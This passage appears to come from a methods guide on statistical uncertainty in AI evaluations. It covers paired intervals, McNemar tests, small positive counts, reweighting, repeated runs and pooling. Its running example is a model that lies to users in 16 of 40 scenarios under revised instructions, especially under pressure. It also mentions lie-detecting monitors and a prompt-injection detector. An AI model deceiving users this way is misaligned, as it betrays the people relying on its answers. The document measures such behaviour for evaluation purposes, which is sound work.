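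Adding imaginary items works for the Bonett–Price interval because one extra item can change a difference in rates by only about 1/n. Adding half an item to each count in a ratio can change the result much more, because if the count in the denominator is zero, the added half is the entire denominator.

For most evaluations, the paired difference is a better summary than the discordant odds ratio because it measures how many more scenarios per hundred would go wrong. The odds ratio is a useful supplement when the number of items is arbitrary, for example because the developer kept adding scenarios on which the model never changes its behaviour. A report that gives the odds ratio should also give b, c and the exact interval.

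### Bayesian paired intervals and the simulation evidence

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons. Before seeing the data, their model treats all success rates between 0% and 100% as equally plausible for each condition. To account for correlation between the two outcomes, it gives each item two hidden scores, one per condition, drawn from a pair of correlated normal distributions. An outcome is a success if its score is above zero. The prior for the correlation has a mean of one third and favours positive values.

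To calculate the interval, their code draws 10,000 combinations of two rates and a correlation from these starting distributions. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the four cells of the observed table, resamples the combinations by those weights, and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates. The same draws give the probability that one model's true rate is higher than the other's, which no p-value or confidence interval can provide, though that probability depends on the starting assumptions.

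In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the paired Bayesian interval had close to the stated coverage with as few as three questions. The Wald and bootstrap intervals they compared it with had coverage well below the stated level in small sets, but they did not test Newcombe's, Tango's or Bonett–Price's intervals. As in their single-rate test, the data came from the distributions that the Bayesian model assumes. They repeated the test with other distributions and with fixed rates. The paired Bayesian and paired Wald intervals had very similar coverage when the two true rates were equal, and the Bayesian interval was more robust when the rates differed.

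Arawjo later compared the Bayesian interval with the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues had left out. The table shows results for synthetic yes/no data with 15 to 100 items and includes one of the study's two versions of Tango's interval.

| 95% interval | Mean coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Worst cell | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 62.9% | 1.0% | 18.6 points |
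| Bayesian paired | 97.4% | 98.6% | 89.0% | 26.7 points |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 27.4 points |
| Tango | 97.6% | 99.2% | 90.7% | 29.1 points |
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 99.2% | 91.7% | 26.1 points |

The bootstrap fails badly because many small sets contain few discordant pairs or none. In one of Arawjo's scenarios, one model alone is right on 8% of items and the other is never right alone. A set of 15 such items has no discordant pairs 29% of the time. The interval is then a single point at zero, which misses the true difference of 8 points. That interval is correct when the true difference is zero, so the bootstrap can have very poor coverage and still seldom produce false positives on average in these simulations.

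Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval because its coverage never fell below 90% in any cell, on synthetic or real data, and it is fast to compute. A modified May–Johnson interval was narrower and had good average coverage, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst cell. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian paired interval deteriorates in sets of more than about 125 items.

The lowest coverage in any cell was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. Each cell had 300 runs, so the gap is eight runs (275 against 267). That could easily be chance, especially since each figure is the lowest of many. Bonett–Price excluded zero less often than the Bayesian interval both when there was no effect (1.2% against 2.3%) and when there was one (20.4% against 24.4%). On these figures, it is somewhat more cautious but not clearly more accurate.

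The evidence against the bootstrap is much stronger than the evidence for any one of the other four. Of those, Bonett–Price is the most practical default, because a reader can calculate it by hand from b, c and n, and it requires no assumption about how the two outcomes are correlated. A developer who wants the probability that B is worse than A needs the Bayesian interval.

Siu and colleagues reported bootstrap intervals next to their exact p-values. For GPT-5.4's 8–1 split on 45 memo scenarios with the permissions list, the bootstrap interval runs from 4.4 to 28.9 points. The Bonett–Price interval for the same counts runs from 1.7 to 28.1 points, based on an adjusted difference of 7/47, or 14.9 points, and a standard error of 6.7 points. The upper limits are similar, but the lower limit is equivalent to two scenarios in 45 for the bootstrap and less than one for Bonett–Price. A lower limit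 closer to zero fits better with the p-value of 0.039, which is fairly close to the cut-off.

The published and Bonett–Price intervals differ more when no outcomes change. In the scenarios about users' own permissions, the author label changed no outcomes for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published interval is 0 to 0, while the Bonett–Price interval is −5.9 to 5.9 percentage points.

### When the test and the interval disagree

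When a test and an interval use the same estimate and standard error, the test rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the interval excludes zero, as Bowyer and colleagues describe for large-sample methods. An exact McNemar test and an approximate interval for the difference are not linked in this way, so they can disagree.

The exact test and the intervals can disagree, as they do for Yang and Wang's experiment with clarified beam questions. All five discordant pairs went towards rejection, and the exact p-value is 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. But the Newcombe, Tango and Bonett–Price intervals for a 5–0 split in 20 items all lie above zero. Neither result is necessarily wrong, because the exact test is conservative and the intervals are designed for roughly 95% coverage on average. The mid-p value is 0.031, which is below 0.05 and so consistent with the intervals.

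With 40 items and up to 24 discordant pairs, the Bonett–Price interval excludes zero whenever the exact test is significant. It also excludes zero on nine splits where the exact test is not significant. The mid-p test is significant on eight of these, such as 7–1 and 9–2, but not on 15–6, where its p-value is 0.052. The 15–6 split is the only one in this range where Bonett–Price and mid-p disagree, so researchers who want a test and an interval that rarely conflict can use them together.

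The interval and the p-value do not match perfectly in sets of other sizes, because only the interval depends on n. A 5–0 split gives a Bonett–Price interval of 0.1 to 23.7 points with 40 items and −0.1 to 9.9 points with 100. The evidence that an effect exists is the same in both cases, so it matters little whether the lower limit falls just above or just below zero.

The exact interval for the discordant odds ratio always agrees with the exact test, but it does not estimate the difference between the rates. It excludes 1 exactly when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. For the 5–0 split, it runs from 0.92 to infinity.

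Adjusting for multiple comparisons can cause a more serious conflict. Yang and Wang adjusted their p-values for 40 tests but showed ordinary 95% Newcombe intervals beside them. When the penalty for wrong answers raised Opus 5's rejections of impossible disks from 9 to 18, the adjusted p-value was 0.14. The Newcombe interval, which does not account for the other 39 comparisons, runs from 23 to 71 points and so seems to rule out zero easily.

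For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of k intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/k). With 40 comparisons, that level is 99.87%, and the multiplier in the formula rises from 1.96 to 3.22. The Bonett–Price interval for the disks then widens from 19–71 points to 3–87 points, with its lower limit still just above zero.

Some researchers avoid the conflict by not using intervals as tests. Haj Ahmed and colleagues treat theirs as a description of uncertainty and base their claims on the size of the differences. But they put an asterisk beside every interval that excludes zero, and many readers will take an asterisk to mean "significant". With their Wald formula, a 4–0 split on 100 questions would get an asterisk, even though the exact p-value is 0.125.

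When a test and an interval disagree, the report should give both and name the methods. Researchers should use the test they chose in advance to decide whether to claim an effect, and the interval to show which effect sizes are compatible with the data. For the clarified beams, a fair report would be that rejections rose by 25 percentage points (5–0 in 20 items, Bonett–Price interval 1 to 44 points, exact p = 0.0625), and that the evidence for an effect is borderline. Reporting "no effect" would ignore the interval, but researchers who called the result significant because the interval excludes zero would be replacing the planned test with a more lenient one after seeing the data.

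## Why positive cases in the teens leave the effect size imprecise

The 14–1 split leaves little doubt that the revised instructions increased lying in the 40 scenarios, but the interval for the increase runs from 14 to 48 percentage points. The interval is wide because there are few positive cases, 3 under the normal instructions and 16 under the revised ones.

### Relative error depends on the number of positive cases

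A rate p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the *relative standard error*, which is the typical error as a share of the rate itself. The number of positive cases k is about n × p, so the result simplifies to

relative standard error ≈ √((1 − p)/k)

When the positive rate p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of positive cases. With 16 positive cases, the relative standard error is about 25%, whether they came from 1,000 items or 40,000. Extra items improve relative precision only by adding positive cases.

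When the outcome is rare, you can get the lower limit of the Wilson interval by dividing the observed rate by a factor, and the upper limit by multiplying the rate by the same factor. For 16 positive cases, the factor is 1.62. If a model lies in 16 of 4,000 scenarios, the observed rate is 0.40% and the interval runs from 0.25% to 0.65%.

| Positive cases | Relative standard error | 95% factor either way | Items needed if the rate is 1% |
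|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2.57 | 400 |
| 10 | 32% | 1.84 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 25% | 1.62 | 1,600 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 1.28 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.22 | 10,000 |
| 384 | 5.1% | 1.11 | 38,400 |

The relative error is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of positive cases, so halving it requires four times as many. For a rare outcome, a 95% margin of 10% of the rate requires 1.96/√k = 0.10, or 384 positive cases. Common outcomes require fewer because 1 − p is smaller, where p is the rate. At a rate of 40%, the same relative margin requires 230 positive cases, or 576 items. The relative standard error is 19% for the developer's 16 out of 40 and 56% for the 3 out of 40.

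The US National Center for Health Statistics uses this arithmetic to decide which death rates to publish, according to Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*. For data from 1989 to 2022, it printed an asterisk in place of any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, meaning a relative standard error of 23% or more. Starting with the 2023 data, a rate must be based on at least 10 deaths and have a 95% interval no wider than 160% of the rate. The agency would have withheld a rate based on 16 deaths under the old rule but would publish it now, although its interval is about 105% as wide as the rate. Kochanek and colleagues still advise considerable caution with small numbers of deaths, which they put at perhaps fewer than 100.

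The margin on a paired difference follows the same square-root rule. In the example, the variance of the paired scores is 0.27, so a 95% margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.27/0.05², or about 410 items. The McNemar sample-size formula gives about 20 items for detecting the example's difference with 80% power, so measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about twenty times as many items as detecting it. At the $48 per attempt that Li and colleagues reported for long agentic tasks, running 410 items under two conditions would cost about $39,000.

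### True cases as the denominator

In the 40 scenarios, the positive cases are the numerator of a rate, whereas the true cases are the denominator of a detector's *sensitivity*. For a monitor that flags lies in transcripts, sensitivity is the number of lies it catches divided by the number of lies in the test set.

Suppose a set of 3,000 transcripts contains 15 lies and the detector catches 12 of them. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 55% to 93%. The n in Wilson's formula is 15, because the 2,985 honest transcripts don't show how well the detector catches lies. They give a precise false-alarm rate, which can make the evaluation look more precise than it is. The miss rate is even less certain in relative terms. The estimate is 20% and the interval runs from 7% to 45%, so the upper limit is more than six times the lower.

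*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. The detector classified 97.4% of the 659 test records correctly. It caught 99.4% of the 311 malicious records, with an interval from 97.7% to 99.8%. But only six records belonged to the intermediate class "suspicious", and it recognized one of them, which gives an interval from 3% to 56%. Recognizing all six would have raised overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the overall figure barely reflects performance on this class.

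Medical researchers plan diagnostic studies around the number of true cases. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* uses Buderer's method, which calculates the number of true cases needed and divides it by the prevalence to get the total sample size. With an expected sensitivity of 85% and an expected prevalence of 25%, the study needed at least 192 participants, of whom about 48 would have scabies. For a lie detector with 80% sensitivity, a margin of error of 5 points would require 246 lies. If 5% of transcripts contained a lie, the developer would have to collect about 4,900 transcripts.

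Similar advice exists for models that predict a patient's risk. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large data set. They concluded that a validation study needs at least 100 events (patients who have the predicted outcome), and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* notes that researchers often treat the number of events as the effective sample size, but finds simulation more reliable than any fixed minimum. These studies assess more than one rate, so their minimums don't transfer directly to AI evaluations, but 15 true cases would be far too few by any of these standards.

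### Ratios, subgroups and rankings

Dividing one uncertain rate by another combines their errors. For two independent rates of a rare outcome, the relative standard error of the ratio is approximately

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of positive cases. If both rates have 16 positive cases, this is 35%, and the true ratio could be twice or half the observed one. Kochanek and colleagues use the same formula for infant mortality, with deaths and births as the two counts. Births are so numerous that they add almost nothing to the error, whereas both counts are usually small when an AI evaluation compares two conditions.

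The behaviour appeared in 16 of the 40 scenarios under the revised instructions and 3 under the normal instructions, a ratio of 5.3. Because the data are paired, the squared relative error of the ratio is the number of discordant pairs (b + c) divided by the product of the two counts, or 15/(3 × 16). The approximate 95% interval for the ratio is therefore 1.8 to 16. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only three positive cases under the normal instructions. If there had been two, the estimated ratio would have been 8, and if there had been four, it would have been 4.

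Rates for subgroups are even less precise because each is based on fewer cases. Suppose there are ten scenarios on each of four topics, and the 16 positive cases split 7, 5, 3 and 1. The interval for the first topic runs from 40% to 89%, and the interval for the last runs from 2% to 40%. Even if the true rate were 40% for every topic, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 31 percentage points on average. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different sub-tasks should not be treated as draws from one distribution, so the size of a whole benchmark does not justify using large-sample formulas on its parts.

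Rankings depend on several differences at once. Suppose one of two models is truly 5 points better and 20% of items are discordant. On 40 items, the better model will score lower about 19% of the time and tie about 11% of the time. Each additional model adds chances for a wrong order. The highest and lowest scores are also too extreme. If five models all have a true rate of 40% and their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 49% and the lowest about 31%. A similar selection effect inflates the effect sizes in significant results from low-powered tests.

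### Which situations the scenarios represent

All of these intervals describe scenarios like the ones in the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states the underlying assumption that the questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, unseen "super-population" of questions. If a developer writes 40 scenarios by hand to provoke lying, that super-population consists of the scenarios the developer might have written for the same purpose, and it doesn't include conversations with actual users.

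The average effect can differ greatly between the two populations even if the effect on each kind of scenario is the same in both. Suppose 20 of the 40 scenarios put the model under pressure, for instance with a deadline it can't meet, and the other 20 are routine.

| Scenario type | Items | Positive under A | Positive under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 20 | 3 | 14 | 55 points |
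| Routine | 20 | 0 | 2 | 10 points |
| All | 40 | 3 | 16 | 32.5 points |

The average is 32.5 points because the developer wrote equal numbers of each type. If 10% of real conversations involve pressure, the average increase is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 10, or 14.5 points. With 2% it is 10.9 points, and with 90% it is 50.5. In each case, the revised instructions add 55 points to lying under pressure and 10 points to routine lying.

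Reweighting the scenarios can reverse the direction of the effect. If a safeguard prevented lies in 20% of pressure scenarios but caused them in 5% of routine ones, an evaluation with equal numbers of each would show a net benefit of 7.5 percentage points. In a product where 10% of conversations involve pressure, the same safeguard would increase lying by 2.5 points.

Health statisticians use this kind of reweighting to compare populations with different age structures. They calculate a death rate for each age group, then average the rates using the age distribution of a standard population as weights. For example, Kochanek and colleagues report a crude death rate of 638.7 per 100,000 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander women, and an age-adjusted rate of 655.4. A developer could do the same with scenario types, weighting each type's result by its share of a sample of real conversations.

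This correction makes the estimate less precise. If 2% of scenarios involve pressure, the estimate depends almost entirely on the routine scenarios, which contain only two discordant pairs. The Bonett–Price interval for the routine difference runs from −8 to 26 points, so the 20 routine scenarios don't even establish that the instructions increase routine lying. Provocative scenarios are efficient for finding an effect, but they provide little information about its size in other scenarios.

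Reweighting also can't make up for a type of conversation missing from the set. If a fifth of real use is long projects and the developer tested only short exchanges, the untested fifth could in principle shift the overall effect by up to 20 points in either direction, and the data could not rule this out.

The proportion of positive cases affects some measures of a detector's performance but not others. Baygin and colleagues hold a classifier's sensitivity at 80% and its *specificity*, the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged, at 90%. When half of all cases are positive, 89% of the flagged cases are truly positive, but when one case in 1,000 is positive, that share falls to 0.8% because negative cases are so common that they produce nearly all the flags. A developer who tests a lie detector on equal numbers of honest and dishonest transcripts therefore can't use the share of correct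 flags to predict how many false alarms reviewers of real transcripts will see.

More items of the same kind would not remove such differences. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how well agent benchmarks rank models. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions, as well as on the model. They define reliability as

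V(model) / (V(model) + V(model, task)/t + V(model, scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s))

where t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds and each V is a variance. V(model, scaffold), for instance, measures how much some models benefit from particular scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain t. Most of the benchmarks had two or three scaffolds, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of their model rankings by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

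Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This result is about rankings, not effect sizes, but it suggests that 40 varied scenarios are more useful than 40 variations on a few ideas. Hardy and colleagues add that good generalization to new tasks of the same kind does not show that a benchmark represents real use.

### More runs per item

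Running each item several times is often cheaper than writing new ones. With K runs of each of n items, the variance of the average score is

(variance between items + variance within items / K) / n

More runs reduce the variance within items, which Wang calls prediction noise, but only more items can reduce the data noise that comes from variance between items.

Miller considers a case where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance is then 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Even an unlimited number of runs could cut it by only two thirds, which would make the interval 42% narrower.

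The benefit depends on how much of the variance lies between items and how much lies within them. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a model in which a share δ of the total variance p(1 − p) lies between items and the remaining 1 − δ lies within them. Miller's case corresponds to δ = 1/3. The table shows the large-sample 95% margin under this model, in percentage points, for a rate of 40%.

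| Share of variance between items | 40 items, 1 run | 40 items, 5 runs | 40 items, unlimited runs | 200 items, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 15.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 15.2 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

Five runs of 40 items require as many attempts as one run of 200 items, but the 200 items give a narrower interval. If the model almost always lies in some scenarios and almost never in others, repeating the runs barely narrows the interval.

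Repeated runs also inflate the number of positive cases. Five runs might turn 16 positive cases out of 40 into 80 out of 200, and the relative error formula would then give 9%. If half the variance lies between items, the correct figure is 15%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows the same mistake with 20 tasks run 20 times each. The average success rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks wrongly gives 2.5 points, and adding more runs shrinks that figure further.

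Miller advises against trying to get around the problem by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In the case with evenly spread success rates, a temperature of zero would make the model always right on half the items and always wrong on the rest. The variance within items would disappear, but the variance between items would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance for a single run at the normal temperature, and more runs could no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. As the temperature rose, the main source of variation shifted from differences between items to differences between answers, while the total stayed about the same.

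Repeated runs help more with a paired difference, because the variance between items then depends only on how much the effect differs across items. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error due to the choice of items was typically less than half of the standard error due to random answers. On SWE-bench Verified, this ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. All of these results come from tests of correct answers. Instructions that provoke lying may have a strong effect in some scenarios and none in others, which would increase the variance between items.

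Some sources of error don't average out within an evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the choice of model, temperature and scoring method among them. If a strict scoring rule gives a count of 16 lies and a lenient one gives 10, more runs will make each count more stable but won't remove the difference between them. The paper recommends reporting how the result changes under alternative choices.

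### Prior information

Arawjo cites work on yes/no evaluation data by Keller and colleagues, who note that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method, such as p-values and confidence intervals. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Bayesian methods can do more with small sets because they add information from elsewhere, but their results then depend on the quality of that information.

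Suppose a similar model lied in 8 of 40 comparable scenarios in an earlier evaluation. A Bayesian analysis can add those 40 scenarios to the new ones, which gives 24 positive cases out of 80 and a 95% interval from 21% to 40%. The Wilson interval for the new data alone runs from 26% to 55%, so the prior narrows the interval by about a third, but it also moves the estimate from 40% to 30%.

If the two models are alike, this is an improvement. But if the new model's true rate is 45%, an interval built this way would contain it only about a third of the time. The developer can protect against this by giving the earlier evaluation less weight. Counting each earlier scenario as a quarter of a new one gives an interval from 23% to 50%, only slightly narrower than Wilson's.

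A neutral prior avoids this danger but adds no real information. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked how often an automatic classifier files security incidents under the right category. One category had a single checked incident. Under a prior that treats all accuracy rates as equally plausible, its 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%, compared with 5% to 95% if no incident had been checked.

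### Models that pool items or tasks

An evaluation with several subgroups can supply its own prior. *Partial pooling* assumes that the subgroups are related and pulls each subgroup's rate towards the overall average:

pooled estimate = w × subgroup rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w is the true variance between subgroups divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. The less reliable the individual rates are, the more the model shrinks them.

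In the example with four topics, the observed rates are 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Their variance is 0.067. Chance should account for about 0.024 of this, which is the sampling variance of a 40% rate on ten items. The remaining 0.043 estimates the true variance, so w is 0.64. The pooled estimates are 59%, 46%, 34% and 21%. If the true variance is close to its estimate, the pooled estimates will on average be closer to the true rates than the observed rates are.

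With only four topics, however, the data barely determine how much to pool. An approximate 95% interval for the variance between topics includes zero and extends to a value that gives w = 0.97. The pooled estimates could therefore reasonably be anything from 40% for every topic to almost the observed rates. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of model and the amount of smoothing as practical problems, and compares the options on held-out data.

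Pooling can also hide the subgroup that matters most. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that shrinking estimates this way improves their total accuracy but may invalidate the inference for any single task. If the true rate of lying on one topic is 70%, the pooled estimate of 59% understates the danger. Reporting the separate estimates too is a sensible precaution. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet, fitted models both with and without pooling across its five tasks.

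*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simulated comparison of two models on three question-answering tasks to argue for pooling. A bootstrap interval for the average difference runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero even though the models differ. The paper prefers a pooled Bayesian model, which uses prior information about the tasks to reduce the noise from the task with few questions. The advantage depends on that information being right. The bootstrap interval is also less misleading than the paper suggests, because an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the models are equal.

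Statistical models can also make better use of repeated runs by pooling data across items. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates quantities such as the chance that a model succeeds on all of 60 attempts at a task, using only five observed attempts. The simple method raises each task's observed success rate to the 60th power. A task with a true success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of five successes in five attempts, in which case the simple method would put the chance of 60 successes at 100%, when the true chance is 0.2%.

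Their method assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0% and 100%. It fits the curve to all the tasks together and calculates the answer from the fitted curve. They checked the estimates against 80 recorded attempts per task. For a collection of 30-task mathematics sets, the average error on two such measures fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points. For sets of 3,600 science questions, it fell from 13.7 to 1.4. Direct estimates did better when the number of attempts was at least as large as the number in the question.

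On AIME 2025, with 30 problems and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide because the method can't make up for the small number of problems. The intervals contained the reference values for all 20 models tested, but this is weaker support than it seems because those values came from the same 30 problems, while the intervals also allow for a different choice of problems. Tironi and colleagues note that their method assumes independent attempts.

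### Claims that need less precision

The data can support a claim about an effect's direction or minimum size even when they leave its exact size uncertain. In the 40 scenarios, the adjusted difference is 31.0 points, with a standard error of 8.6. Putting the whole 5% error on one side gives a lower bound of 31.0 − 1.645 × 8.6, or about 17 points. The developer can say that, in scenarios like these, the revised instructions increase lying by at least 17 points. The data are not compatible with a trivial increase, say less than 5 points.

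Other quantities have similar bounds. At least 72% of discordant pairs favour the revised instructions, or odds of 2.6 to 1. The detector that caught 12 of 15 lies has a sensitivity of at least 56%. We need no interval to show that the model can lie to its user, since it did so in 16 scenarios.

Estimating a lower bound for real use requires further assumptions. For the 20 pressure scenarios alone, the lower bound on the increase in lying is 27 points. If at least 10% of real conversations involve similar pressure, and the revised instructions don't reduce lying in the others, the increase in real use is at least 2.7 points. This is far below the observed 32.5 points, but it may be enough to reject the revised instructions.

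The number of scenarios needed for a decision depends on how far the true effect is from the threshold. Suppose the true increase is 32.5 points and the developer will withdraw the instructions if the evaluation shows an increase above some threshold. About 42 scenarios would give 80% power for a threshold of 10 points, but a threshold of 30 points would require about 3,400 for the same power.
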